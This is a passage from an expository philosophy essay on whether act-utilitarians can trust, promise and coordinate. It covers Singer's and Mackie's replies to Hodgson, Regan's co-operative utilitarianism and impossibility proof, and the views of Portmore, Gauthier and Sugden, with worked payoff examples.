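To see the effect of this fraction, suppose that in the late train example the traveller has a 51 per cent chance of taking the answer at face value and a 49 per cent chance of assuming the opposite. The result is worth 1 if she ends up with the right belief about the train and 0 otherwise.

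1. A true answer is worth 0.51 and a false one 0.49, so the speaker will tell the truth.
2. The traveller knows that he is an act-utilitarian who knows about her 51 per cent, so she can work out that he will tell the truth. She should now be nearly certain of his answer.
3. The speaker can work this out as well. A true answer is now worth nearly 1 and a false one almost nothing.

The first step would be the same if the chance were 50.1 per cent, because all that matters is whether the chance is above or below 50 per cent. If either person has even a faint expectation, and both know of it, the same reasoning strengthens it.

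The MIT handout questions whether we have reason to believe there is any tilt at all. Piper thinks Singer's examples seem convincing only because we already live among people who tell the truth. It is plausible that human beings who learned a language by hearing it used truthfully find it easier to take a remark as true, but this is less obvious for people who did not. Singer's reply, like Lewis's, depends on a fact about the people involved that doesn't follow from their shared goal.

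Piper also questions Singer's assumption that act-utilitarians would have no motive to lie. They would be free of self-interest, malice and pride, but benevolence can also be a reason to lie. The handout's example is telling someone that he looks lovely in a hat. In Singer's growth argument, the speaker tells the truth because the hearer will do better if she believes it. When she would be happier with a false belief, the same reasoning favours the lie. Lewis's premise excludes such cases, since it covers only those where it is best for the other person to have true beliefs.

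This does limited damage. Someone who asks whether a hat suits her should doubt a compliment, but a traveller who asks about a train has no such reason for doubt, because both people want her to catch it. Trust among act-utilitarians would then be strong on practical questions where everyone gains from accuracy, and weak where a kind person might not be fully truthful.

### Promises as predictions

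Singer treated promises as a special case of telling the truth. On his account, an act-utilitarian who promises to do something sincerely predicts that he will do it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, the promiser now believes that the act will have the best consequences, and he will do it unless that turns out to be false. In judging this, he will count the harm of disappointing someone who relied on him. If the hearer believes the prediction, she can plan around it.

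Ann can make this kind of promise to Ben. If her word makes him think the chance that she will come is greater than 1/11, he should get the timber ready. Once he has, her coming is worth 10, and her staying away is worth −1 because his preparations are wasted. She will therefore come unless she finds something else to do that is worth more than 11. In that case Ben would not want her to come, because he also wants the best total.

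According to the handout, this is probably not as good as an ordinary promise. "I promise to come" would mean "I'll come if I think it best, and at present I do", so Ben could be less sure that Ann will come. Mackie accepted that promising would have only a limited role in an act-utilitarian society. He explains in his abstract on PhilArchive that promises normally help people with divergent purposes to compromise. Ann and Ben share a purpose, so they don't need a promise to stop her from pursuing an aim that he opposes. Ben needs a reliable forecast of where she will be on Saturday, and a sincere prediction could provide one.

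Even so, Ben can rely on the prediction only as far as he has reason to believe it. Because Singer treats promises as statements, his whole case rests on his argument about truth-telling.

### Mackie's pavement

Mackie imagines two people walking towards each other on a pavement, about to collide. He asks why he could not call out "Go to your left!" if the other person also speaks English. She knows that he only wants to get past safely, and she wants the same, so she will do as he asks. Mackie also made stronger claims about what rational partners would do without any message, but this argument relies only on the call.

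The example avoids one of Hodgson's difficulties because an instruction is neither true nor false, so she doesn't have to ask whether Mackie is lying. She only has to ask why he called out, and his goal seems to provide the answer. He had nothing to gain from calling out except getting the two of them past each other, so he must have thought it would affect what she did.

Singer had a similar thought about the film. He asked why anyone would bother to speak if the hearer were as likely to take the remark for false as for true. On this argument, speaking is evidence that the speaker expects to have some effect. If that is right, the hearer's first slight inclination to believe the remark comes from two known facts about the speaker, that he wants the best result and that he bothered to speak, and doesn't depend on how easily people believe things.

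### Hearers who ignore the message

In his book chapter *The Inadequacy of Act-Utilitarianism*, Regan objects that Singer and Mackie overlook the possibility that a hearer will neither believe nor disbelieve a remark. They consider only belief and disbelief, and argue that belief has a slight advantage. Singer thinks it is easier to take a remark as true than as false, but Regan answers that ignoring it is easiest of all.

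The earlier example of the traveller who asks a stranger which of two roads leads to the hospital shows when it is reasonable to ignore a message. Getting there promptly is worth 1 and taking the wrong road is worth 0. She could also wait for a taxi, which would get her there late and is worth 0.6 whatever the stranger tells her.

| | The stranger names the right road | The stranger names the wrong road |
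|---|---|---|
| **She takes the road he names** | 1 | 0 |
| **She takes the other road** | 0 | 1 |
| **She waits for the taxi** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose she thinks it 51 per cent likely that the stranger will name the right road. Taking the road he names is worth 0.51, taking the other one is worth 0.49, and waiting is worth 0.6, so she waits. If he knows this, he knows his answer will make no difference. Telling the truth and lying both lead to a total of 0.6, so act-utilitarianism permits either. She then has no new reason to trust him, and her estimate stays at 51 per cent.

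If there is no taxi, 51 per cent confidence is again enough for her to take the road he names, and her confidence then grows as it did with the late train. If there is a taxi, she will act on what he tells her only if she is more than 60 per cent confident, so being slightly more confident than not is too little.

So Singer's and Mackie's mechanism works from a tiny beginning only when the hearer has no safe alternative. Neither the traveller nor the stranger has done anything wrong by act-utilitarian standards, yet together they lose 0.4. She does best to wait because he might tell her anything, and since she will wait, nothing he tells her does any harm.

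Singer and Mackie have a good answer, although it needs one more assumption, that the stranger isn't certain she will wait. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she will take the road he names, a 1 per cent chance that she will take the other road, and a 94 per cent chance that she will wait. Naming the right road is worth 0.05 + (0.94 × 0.6), or 0.614. Naming the wrong one is worth 0.01 + (0.94 × 0.6), or 0.574. He should tell the truth, even though she will almost certainly ignore him. If she knows he reasons this way, she can be confident that he will tell the truth, and she should take his road instead of the taxi.

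The stranger may also have to go to some trouble to answer. If speaking lowers utility by 0.01 and nobody deliberately takes the other road, an act-utilitarian will speak only if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 40 chance that she will follow his directions. So when he speaks, she learns that he thought he might influence her. This is the argument in Singer's remark about bothering to speak, and it makes a hearer who ignores everything harder to defend than she first appeared.

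Regan replies to Mackie's pavement example by pointing out that people make noises for many reasons. When Mackie calls out "Go to your left!", he might just be enjoying the sensations in his throat. Regan agrees that he wouldn't think so if he met Mackie in the street, because they live in a world where people have long talked to each other. But in a world where nobody had yet used sounds to communicate, people would make sounds only for other reasons, so a hearer would have better grounds for taking the call as exercise for the larynx than as advice.

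This also undermines the stranger's calculation. He could compare the chances of her taking the road he named and the other road only because both of them understood what it was to name a road. If his words had no established meaning, she could not lean towards taking them at face value. Mackie takes this for granted when he describes the other pedestrian in his example as a fellow English speaker.

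Regan's objection is therefore much stronger against act-utilitarians who have never had a language than against people like us who became act-utilitarians tomorrow. Converts would keep their vocabulary, their memories and their habit of listening, but these wouldn't guarantee that they trusted one another. If people in a society had learned to ignore each other's assurances, they could go on ignoring them, and each person would be right to do so as long as the others did.

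Regan says that Singer's and Mackie's arguments refute Hodgson, because Hodgson claimed that act-utilitarians cannot possibly make use of agreements, and Singer and Mackie have described how they could. Regan does not object to critics who argue only that such agreements are possible, but he suspects that Singer and Mackie sometimes meant that act-utilitarians could certainly make use of them. If so, the traveller who is right to wait for her taxi is a counterexample to their claim.

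## Regan's case that a shared goal is not enough, and his co-operative utilitarianism

The traveller who waits for a taxi and the stranger who might tell her anything both do what act-utilitarianism requires, but together they lose 0.4. Regan thought the same kind of failure was possible in most cases utilitarians argue about, including voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources. He also thought that no theory dealing only with which acts to perform could be repaired to avoid it. His alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, requires people to work out who is willing to co-operate with them before they decide what to do.

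### Three properties a theory might have

Regan thinks two ideas make utilitarianism attractive. One is that each person should do as much good as she can in her circumstances. The other is that if everyone followed the right theory, they would do as much good as they could together. He turns each idea into a property of theories, and adds a third property for cases where only some people follow the theory.

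A theory has individual success, which Regan calls PropAU, if anyone who does what it requires produces the best results she can, given how everyone else behaves. It has success under full compliance, which he calls PropCOP, if people who all did what it requires would produce the best results they could as a group. It is adaptable if the people who do what it requires, however many there are, produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves.

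The project that needs sixty helpers out of a hundred people shows how these properties differ. Sixty helpers produce 110 units, and anyone who stays out produces 1 unit alone, so the best total is 110 + 40 = 150. Suppose that thirty people refuse to join. A theory with success under full compliance then guarantees nothing, because not everyone is complying. A theory with individual success guarantees only that each of the other seventy does her best given what the rest do. All seventy meet that condition if they all stay out, since anyone who joined alone would waste her unit. The total is then 100. An adaptable theory would guarantee that sixty of the seventy join, for a total of 150. If sixty people refused, it would guarantee that the remaining forty, who are too few to succeed, stayed out.

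Act-utilitarianism has individual success by definition. The reverse case is a theory that requires each person to do her part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone followed it. Where only one pattern is best, this theory has success under full compliance but lacks individual success. If Poof is not going to push his button, the theory still requires Whiff to push, and the total is 0 when Whiff could have made it 6 by not pushing.

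### Why act-utilitarianism is indeterminate

The total for Whiff and Poof is 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he can given what the other does, so both have satisfied act-utilitarianism. Yet they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so act-utilitarianism does not guarantee the best outcome even when everyone follows it.

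Regan calls a theory indeterminate if, in some cases, everyone can satisfy it through different patterns of behaviour, some worse than others. If we know only that Whiff and Poof both satisfied act-utilitarianism, we can't tell whether they produced 10 or 6. The hundred-person project is indeterminate too. Everyone satisfies act-utilitarianism if exactly sixty people join, but also if nobody joins, when the total is 50 units lower.

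This problem is different from the long-standing complaint that act-utilitarianism is hard to apply, because it can arise without either Whiff or Poof miscalculating. Even if each knew exactly what the other was doing, he could truthfully say afterwards that acting differently would have made things worse.

Regan accepts that pushing is the obvious thing for both of them to do. But he denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious, since they also satisfy the theory if neither pushes. An agreement to push does not solve this problem, because they would still satisfy the theory if both broke the agreement.

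### Guessing that the other could do either

One defence of act-utilitarianism starts from an agent who has no idea what his partner will do. If Whiff treats Poof's two acts as equally likely, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so he pushes. Poof reasons the same way, and they get 10.

Regan first replies that this changes the subject. On the objective version, Whiff's obligation depends on what Poof does, so Whiff's ignorance is irrelevant. He then argues that the good result is an accident of the numbers, and offers a case with different ones:

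| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose each thinks the other equally likely to push or not. For Whiff, pushing is worth (10 + 5)/2, or 7.5, and not pushing is worth (0 + 6)/2, or 3, so he pushes. For Poof, pushing is worth (10 + 0)/2, or 5, and not pushing is worth (5 + 6)/2, or 5.5, so he doesn't push. Together they get 5, half of the 10 they could have had and less than the 6 they would get if neither pushed. Poof would push only if he thought the chance of Whiff's pushing was greater than 6/11.

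Thinking further about each other doesn't help them. If each works out what the other would do after guessing in this way, Whiff will expect Poof not to push and will stop pushing himself, since 6 is better than 5. Poof will expect Whiff to push and will push too, since 10 is better than 5. Only Poof now pushes, so the total is 0. Another round of the same reasoning brings the total back to 5, and it keeps alternating between 5 and 0. This would end only if one of them changed his mind while the other did not, and they might then settle on 6 instead of 10.

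### Smart's proposal to randomise

Another defence points out that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so act-utilitarianism must require the same act from both, and the best act for both to perform is pushing. Regan's answer is a case in which people in identical positions do best by acting differently:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

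If they have to do the same thing, both should push, for a total of 3. But then neither satisfies act-utilitarianism, because either could have raised the total to 4 by not pushing. They both satisfy it only if exactly one pushes (leaving aside choices made by chance), and nothing in the table settles which one.

Smart suggested that in cases like this each act-utilitarian should leave his choice to chance, using whatever probability would be best for everyone to use. Suppose each pushes with probability *q*. The expected total is

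3*q*² + 4 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 5*q*²,

which is highest when *q* is 0.8. Both then push 64 per cent of the time and exactly one pushes 32 per cent of the time, so the expected total is (0.64 × 3) + (0.32 × 4), or 3.2. This is better than the 3 they would get if both always pushed, and much better than the 2.75 they would get by tossing a fair coin. It is still less than 4, so randomising doesn't guarantee the best results.

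Regan also doubts that the proposal is act-utilitarian. If Poof pushes with probability 0.8, Whiff's pushing is worth (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 4), or 3.2, and his not pushing is worth 0.8 × 4, which is also 3.2. Whatever Whiff does, he satisfies act-utilitarianism, so the theory gives him no reason to randomise. If Poof pushes with any other probability, one of Whiff's acts is better, and he should do that one. At 0.7, for example, pushing is worth 3.3 and not pushing 2.8.

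Smart regarded randomising as a convention among act-utilitarians who can expect each other to reason alike. But once everyone randomises in Smart's way, act-utilitarianism doesn't require anyone to go on doing so. Promising is different, because when people generally keep their promises, others rely on each person to keep hers, and so act-utilitarianism requires her to. Regan concludes that Smart was really proposing a form of co-operative utilitarianism, without having worked it out.

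### Why no theory about acts alone will do

Regan proves that no "exclusively act-oriented" theory can combine individual success with success under full compliance. Such a theory selects one or more of the acts open to a person, possibly depending on what other people do. She satisfies the theory if and only if she does one of the selected acts, however she came to do it.

Under act-utilitarianism, which is exclusively act-oriented, Whiff should push if Poof pushes and not push if Poof doesn't. Familiar forms of rule-utilitarianism are also exclusively act-oriented.

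The proof uses the original buttons, with totals of 10, 6 and 0. Suppose an exclusively act-oriented theory, T, has both individual success and success under full compliance.

1. If Poof doesn't push, T must select at least one of Whiff's two acts, since otherwise it would require the impossible.
2. T cannot select pushing. If it did, Whiff could satisfy T by pushing and produce 0 when he could have produced 6, so T would lack individual success.
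3. T therefore selects not pushing. Since T is concerned only with acts, Whiff satisfies it simply by not pushing.
4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies T simply by not pushing.
5. Now suppose that neither pushes. By steps 3 and 4, both satisfy T.
6. They have produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so T lacks success under full compliance, which contradicts the supposition.

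It follows that no such theory is adaptable, because an adaptable theory would have both properties. If everyone complies with an adaptable theory, the group that complies is the whole population, and it does as well as possible. Anyone who complies belongs to a group that does as well as possible, and Regan has already shown that each member of such a group does the best she can individually.

The argument depends on step 3. If T could require more than an act, such as a correct judgement about whether Poof was willing to co-operate, Whiff might fail to satisfy T even though he rightly didn't push. We then couldn't conclude in step 5 that both had satisfied T.

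The proof also rules out the compromise of doing your part in the best pattern if the others do theirs, and otherwise doing the best you can. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both have complied, because each is doing the best he can given that the other hasn't done his part. Giving act-utilitarians an infallible method for finding the right act wouldn't help either. If neither is pushing, each would use it to conclude, correctly, that he shouldn't push.

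Regan says the same argument works without the buttons, in any case that meets three conditions. People must agree about which acts are on the list, act-utilitarianism must be indeterminate, and there must be an inferior pattern in which act-utilitarianism requires each person to do exactly what she is doing. He thinks voting, taxpaying and keeping agreements plausibly meet these conditions.

The proof doesn't cover some strange theories. One tells Whiff and Poof each to push if the other pushes, and otherwise to not push and to think of a higher number than the other does. If neither pushes, they can't both comply, because they can't both think of the higher number. They can both comply only by pushing. Adaptability alone is therefore a poor test of whether a theory is sensible. Regan claims that his own theory is better because any number of people can meet its requirements, and because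 it leads them to the good pattern instead of adding a rule that they must break if they follow the bad one.

We could also accept the proof and keep act-utilitarianism. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, Richard Chappell's 2010 blog post about Regan's book, presents the theorem as a serious problem for traditional theories. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that both groups and individuals can have obligations. On his view, Whiff and Poof together ought to push, although Whiff alone ought not to if Poof isn't going to, and the results would be best if groups did what they ought to do.

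Chappell answered that individuals could still do everything they ought to do and end up with the worse result. He also found it unclear what an obligation on a set of people amounts to, since only individuals make decisions. Ord's proposal allows us to say that the pair went wrong when neither pushed, but it doesn't help Whiff decide what to do before he knows what Poof will do.

### Co-operating with whoever else is co-operating

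Co-operative utilitarianism requires each person to co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating, in producing the best consequences possible given how the non-co-operators behave. Regan explains what co-operating means through cases in which it fails. He adds to the original case the condition that not pushing is in each person's own interest, whatever the other does.

Suppose Poof cares only about himself and mistakenly believes that pushing will benefit him. Whiff discovers this and pushes as well, so they get 10. They have not co-operated, since Poof wasn't trying to achieve anything with Whiff. They also haven't co-operated if Poof means well but wrongly thinks that the best pattern is for him to push alone. Whiff can push too, but if Poof knew this, he would think Whiff was spoiling the plan.

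Co-operation therefore requires more than the right acts. Whiff and Poof must each be trying to get the best result together, understand the consequences, and recognise that the other is trying and understands. We could extend this list without end, to Whiff's beliefs about Poof's beliefs about Whiff's beliefs. Regan thinks people can co-operate without infinitely many beliefs, provided they have the basic ones and no false beliefs further up the list. This makes his account less demanding than the assumption of common knowledge.

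A person who follows the theory goes through five steps:

1. She holds herself ready to do her part in the best plan for the co-operators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. She identifies the other people who are willing to do the same, who understand the situation, and who correctly identify their fellow co-operators.
3. She works out how everyone else will behave.
4. She works out the best pattern of behaviour for the co-operators, given what the others will do.
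5. She does her part in that pattern.

If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff finds that he is the only co-operator. The best pattern for a group of one is the best act for that person, so he doesn't push, as act-utilitarianism requires. If Poof is a co-operator too, the best pattern is for both to push.

A case about a lawn shows how co-operative utilitarianism differs from asking "what if everyone did that?" In a year, people have a thousand opportunities to take a short cut across the lawn, and the best number of crossings is a hundred. But five hundred selfish people are going to cross anyway, which is enough to do all the possible damage. Asking "what if everyone did that?" would keep most or all of the others off the grass, although staying off would no longer protect it. Under co-operative utilitarianism, as under act-utilitarianism, they should all cross, because co-operators take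 the selfish people's behaviour as given and plan with each other how best to respond.

### Identifying co-operators without a circle

The second of the five steps seems circular. Whiff should count Poof as a co-operator only if Poof correctly identifies the co-operators. Whether Poof does so depends on whether Whiff is a co-operator, which depends on whether Whiff has identified Poof correctly. If the theory allowed each to count the other as a non-co-operator, and each was right because the other had done the same, both could comply without pushing, and co-operative utilitarianism would be indeterminate too. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar theory much earlier, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory.

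Regan works toward a solution through several procedures that fail. In the simplest, Whiff counts anyone who is willing and trying to follow the procedure as a co-operator. Suppose Poof is willing but misreads the consequences and concludes that Whiff should push alone. Whiff follows the procedure perfectly, relies on Poof, and pushes, but gets 0.

Having Whiff check whether Poof has made a mistake is not enough, because Poof might make his first mistake during his own check, by wrongly deciding that Whiff has made an error. Poof then drops Whiff from the plan and doesn't push, while Whiff, who found no mistakes in Poof's earlier reasoning, pushes alone. A second check to catch errors in the first would have the same weakness, and so would a third. A single check that also looked for errors in itself would bring back the circle.

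The procedure that Regan settles on can be simplified as follows:

1. Begin by counting everyone else as a co-operator.
2. Drop anyone who won't follow through on his own conclusions, for instance because he will lose his nerve at the last moment.
3. Work out what the people you have dropped will do, and then the best plan for everyone who is left.
4. Check whether anyone who is left has made a mistake at an earlier step. If so, drop those who have, and go back to step 3.
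5. If nobody has, check whether anyone who is left is going back over his reasoning again. If someone is, drop those who aren't, and go back to step 3 yourself. If nobody is, stop and do your part in the plan.

The check at step 4 avoids the circle because it concerns only mistakes at earlier steps. Suppose Whiff and Poof each drop the other the first time they reach this step. Neither had made a mistake before then, so each was wrong to drop the other, and neither has followed the procedure correctly. Neither can defend what he did by pointing out that the other did the same. "Earlier" refers to the order of the steps, not to time, so they don't need to deliberate at the same moment.

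The check at step 5 catches last-minute mistakes. Suppose again that Poof wrongly drops Whiff, and that Whiff has found nothing wrong so far. Because Poof has dropped someone, he goes back to work out a new plan. Whiff recognises this and does the same. This time Poof's mistake is at an earlier step, so Whiff finds it, drops Poof and works out that Poof won't push. Whiff therefore doesn't push either, and they get 6, the best he can do given Poof's behaviour.

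Regan proves that people who follow the full procedure correctly never drop one another, eventually drop everyone who has made a mistake, and finish in a finite number of steps. They therefore all act on the same plan, the best one for them as a group. Co-operative utilitarianism does not depend on the details of this procedure, but the proof shows that an adaptable theory of its kind is logically possible.

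If only correct followers are left, they may all stop or all go round again, and the procedure doesn't determine which. Regan compares this with the position of Whiff and Poof under act-utilitarianism, since in both cases the right choice for each agent depends on what the others do. But the followers reach the same plan whether they stop after one round or three, so this indeterminacy doesn't make the outcome worse.

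However, the guarantee covers only people who satisfy the theory, which requires correct beliefs about the others. If Whiff and Poof are both sincere but each wrongly suspects the other of being selfish, neither will push, and they will get 6. They will have satisfied act-utilitarianism but not co-operative utilitarianism. The second theory's description of them seems better, but they are no better off. Regan admits that someone who tries wholeheartedly to follow his theory may well fail, and he claims only to have described what success would be.

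### When they have only evidence about each other

Regan states his theory in the objective version, so Whiff has to be right about Poof, but how he came to be right does not matter. Chappell considers what happens if we go instead by what people have reason to expect.

Suppose Whiff and Poof know nothing about each other except that both satisfy act-utilitarianism. They might have some outside reason to expect each other to push, but they might also have a reason to expect the opposite, and then neither would push. If each instead knows that the other satisfies co-operative utilitarianism, they are certain to get 10, because Whiff can infer that Poof has correctly recognised him as a co-operator and will therefore push. Chappell counts this in the theory's favour, since two people who know they are both successfully following the correct moral theory should not end up with the worse result.

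But Whiff needs to know more than that Poof accepts the theory and means to follow it, since Poof might do both and still misjudge him. Suppose Whiff assigns probability *r* to Poof being a co-operator who has recognised him as one, and believes that Poof won't push otherwise. Pushing then has the higher expected value if *r* is greater than 3/8, the same threshold an act-utilitarian faces.

With partial evidence, the two theories can give Whiff the same advice. Co-operative utilitarianism gives him an advantage if he has good evidence that Poof is following it, because he can then predict that Poof will push. He couldn't predict this from evidence that Poof is following act-utilitarianism. He can't get the evidence from either theory, and Chappell warns that matters become more complicated once we replace objective obligations with rational expectations.

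### Several equally good plans

Regan's proof initially assumes that the co-operators have only one best plan. If there are several, he adds a step in which each co-operator tentatively picks one and checks whether the others have picked the same one. If not, they all choose again until their choices happen to match. He admits that this isn't remotely practical in most cases, so he offers three techniques for people who have already recognised each other as co-operators but can't communicate.

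People who share a goal can look for something that makes one plan stand out. Regan imagines asking two people to name the same baseball player from a list of Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax. He expects anyone who knows a little baseball to choose Koufax, who was a pitcher, while the other two were great hitters. Koufax is the obvious choice only because they are trying to match, and there is no reason to expect most people to name him if they were simply asked to pick a player.

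They can also settle for a plan that isn't the best but is easier to agree on. Suppose two people each choose one of three options. They get 2 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second, 3 if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. If nothing distinguishes the two plans worth 3, they have an even chance of matching if each picks one of them, so their expected total is 1.5. They would do better if both chose the first option, which guarantees 2.

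Finally, they can randomise, as Smart proposed. Regan thinks this is good advice for co-operators, though he denies that act-utilitarianism requires it. When the same people face a choice repeatedly, they can get a similar result without randomising. If a hundred people each have ten of the thousand opportunities to cross the lawn, and each person crosses exactly once, there will be a hundred crossings, which is the best number.

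These techniques improve the odds but don't guarantee the best results, and Regan says that following them won't always satisfy his theory. The first technique relies on people's tendency to notice the same things, as Lewis's and Schelling's accounts of salience do.

### The cost of requiring a way of deciding

A theory that requires people to decide in a particular way has a weakness that act-utilitarianism lacks, because deciding in that way can itself have consequences. Regan's definitions of the three properties leave these consequences out and count only the results of people's chosen acts. He discusses two kinds of case in which this matters. In one, working out who is co-operating takes more time and effort than the better result is worth. In the other, a mad telepath will blow up Macy's department store if he detects Whiff using the procedure.

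Requiring only the act that the procedure would have selected, whether or not anyone uses it, does not avoid the problem, because this would be another exclusively act-oriented theory, which the theorem rules out. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both selfish and neither pushes. If Whiff had used the procedure, he would have found that Poof was not a co-operator and therefore chosen not to push, so he has done the act it would have selected. The same is true of Poof, so both have complied and they get 6.

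We might instead have Whiff use co-operative utilitarianism to decide whether to use it for the buttons. This works if the telepath objects only to its use for the buttons. But the telepath might also object to its use for the earlier decision, and we would then need a still earlier decision.

Regan concludes that no theory can be perfect by his standards. A theory that only selects acts can't be adaptable, and if a theory requires anything more than an act, someone might attach a penalty to that extra requirement. He thinks his own theory comes closest, because telepaths who could penalize people for how they decide are rare, and the burden of deciding is usually small compared with the gains from co-ordination. He adds that act-utilitarians rely on rules of thumb in practice, and a telepath could just as easily penalize the use of those.

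Co-operating takes less effort in practice than the full procedure suggests. Regan recommends a rough version in which people estimate who is willing to co-operate, what everyone else will do and what the best plan is, without repeatedly checking each other's reasoning. In a large group, they need only estimate how many people of each kind are willing. Someone deciding whether to cross the lawn needs to know roughly how many others will stay off it, but not who they are.

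A commenter on Chappell's post gave a more realistic example than the telepath. Suppose the buttons work only for a moment, and identifying a co-operator takes longer than that. Co-operative utilitarians will always miss their chance, whereas act-utilitarians might get it right. Chappell accepted the worry but thought this was a different kind of failure from that of act-utilitarians, who choose a worse option when a better one is available. Co-operative utilitarians choose well among their options, but following the theory has left them with fewer. He also noted that the theory requires only a true belief about who will co-operate, which need not involve a long inquiry.

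The distinction is fair if we are asking which theory is better constructed, but someone deciding how to live might care more about how often each kind of failure happens. Regan has reasons for thinking that failures of co-ordination are more common and do more harm, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

### Other people as weather, or as partners

The philosopher Douglas Portmore later suggested another way of going beyond acts. His *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* (2013) begins with a co-ordination problem that involves only one person. You are driving behind a slow truck and will lose your job if you are late. If you accelerate and change lanes, you keep both your job and your licence. If you do only one, you crash and lose both. If you do neither, you lose only your job. You are so angry that you intend to ram the truck, so if you accelerate, you won't change lanes.

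On the view Portmore calls actualist, when you decide what to do with your foot, you should take as given what you will in fact do with your hands. You therefore ought not to accelerate, since you would hit the truck. Portmore finds this strange because your hands will do whatever you intend, so you could change your mind and do both.

The opposite view, possibilism, requires you to do your part in the best pattern that everyone involved could carry out if they all had the right intentions. This gives the right answer in the car case. But if Poof is set on not pushing, possibilism still requires Whiff to push, because both could push if they had the right intentions, and the total would be 0. Portmore rejects possibilism because of a similar two-button case involving characters called Coop and Uncoop.

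Portmore argues that whether you should rely on another person or treat her behaviour like the path of a hurricane depends on whether you can ensure that she will co-operate, for example by having the right attitudes yourself. In his theory, a person's basic duty is to have the beliefs, desires and intentions that she has good enough reason to have. She ought to perform an act only if fulfilling this duty would ensure that she performs it.

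Portmore and Regan agree that consequentialists should care about what goes on in people's minds as well as what they do. Regan requires true beliefs about who is co-operating, while Portmore requires attitudes that are supported by reasons. Portmore's condition is easy to meet in the car, where the driver's intentions control both his hands and his foot. It is harder to see how Whiff could meet it, because he has no influence over Poof, and having the right attitudes would not be enough to make Poof push.

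## The view that rational partners with one goal will choose the best outcome

Whiff and Poof each want the best total, each knows that the other wants it too, and both can see that 10 is more than 6. It seems that two sensible people in this position would both push, without needing Regan's procedure or Portmore's theory. Several philosophers and game theorists have defended this view. Their critics mostly agree that the two should push, but dispute whether act-utilitarianism, or individual rationality of any kind, explains why.

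### Mackie's claim that the choice is obvious

Mackie assumed that the two partners are rational and well-meaning, that they know which combination of acts leads to which result, and that they know all this about each other. In a passage Regan quotes, Mackie concluded that they will act, "even independently, as if their choices were concerted". He pointed out that game theorists usually study people playing against each other, whereas these partners share a goal.

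Regan agrees that pushing is the obvious choice but points out that Mackie's passage never mentions the act-utilitarian principle. Mackie describes what two sensible people would do, but he does not argue that they would do it because act-utilitarianism requires it. He also overlooks the pattern in which neither pushes, which also satisfies the objective version of the theory, even if it was reasonable for each to expect the other to push.

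Regan was an act-utilitarian when he began his book, and he understands the feeling that act-utilitarians can surely manage whatever ordinary people manage by common sense. He answers that a defender of the theory has to show that it agrees with common sense, rather than assume it does.

Mackie's claim does better on the expected-value version. If Whiff has good reason to think Poof will find pushing obvious, he can put the chance of Poof pushing well above 3/8, and he should push. But his reason then includes a belief about what people like Poof find obvious, which he didn't get from the theory.

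Another argument tries to do without any such belief. Whiff reasons that if he pushes, the right act for Poof will be to push, and if he doesn't, the right act for Poof will be not to push. Poof, being an act-utilitarian, will do the right act in either case, so Whiff concludes that he is choosing between outcomes worth 10 and 6.

Regan replies that the argument confuses two things we might mean by calling Poof an act-utilitarian. We might mean that Poof does the right act given what Whiff in fact does. This is true of Poof when neither pushes, even if he would still have done nothing had Whiff pushed. Or we might mean that Poof would do the right act whatever Whiff did. Whiff's argument needs this stronger claim, but it amounts to saying that Whiff's choice determines Poof's, although neither can influence the other. If the claim were true of both, each one's act would determine the other's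 and also depend on it, which Regan finds "very paradoxical".

### Gauthier's extra principle

Gauthier (1975), in *Coordination*, took a more careful line than Mackie, though he noted that Mackie had briefly sketched the same type of argument. He conceded that people who use act-utilitarianism as their only principle may end up with the worse of two equilibria. But he argued that Hodgson had not shown that the theory was inconsistent, or that nobody could add to it. Gauthier proposed adding a "principle of coordination", under which each person should do her part in an equilibrium if it is better than every other.

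Economists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it is at least as good for everyone as every other equilibrium, and better for someone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) included payoff dominance in their general theory of how rational players select an equilibrium. According to Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Harsanyi and Selten gave it first priority, with a qualification for cases where players have no common way of telling their options apart. Such players can't be sure of matching, so they must allow for the chance of a mismatch before deciding which plan is best. The payoff-dominant equilibrium for Whiff and Poof is for both to push, so they get 10 under both Gauthier's principle and Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

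Gauthier had to rule out reapplying his principle to part of a group. If we treated one person's recommended act as fixed in a group of three or more and applied the principle again to the rest, they might have a different best equilibrium, and the principle would then contradict itself. The restriction makes no difference for people with a single common goal, because if the others could do better while the first person kept to her part, the original pattern would not have been the best one.

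The principle is consistent with act-utilitarianism, because if everyone follows the principle, everyone satisfies the theory. Gauthier also thought it was in the spirit of act-utilitarianism, since each person considers only the consequences of acts and wants them to be as good as possible. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks this misses Hodgson's point. An act-utilitarian asks what her own act will bring about, whereas the principle is about what several people should do to bring about the best result together.

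Sugden illustrates the difference with two footballers. A has the ball, an opponent is closing in, and there is no time to talk. A can pass left or right, and his team-mate B can run left or right to meet the pass. If both go left, the chance of a goal is 10 per cent. If both go right, it is 11 per cent, and if they go different ways it is zero.

The day before, their coach foresaw the situation and told them both to go right. A asked why, and the coach answered that this would give them the best chance of scoring. A agreed that he wanted to score, but said going right would help only if B went right too. The coach pointed out that B was in the room and had heard the same thing. A replied that the coach had given B no more reason to go right than he had given A. The coach was answering what the two should do together, while A was asking what he should do given what he expected B to do.

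In practice A would probably leave the meeting expecting B to go right, because footballers tend to do what their coach tells them. But that tendency is another useful fact about people, like the one about the parachutists' bridge, and the coach did not mention it in the argument.

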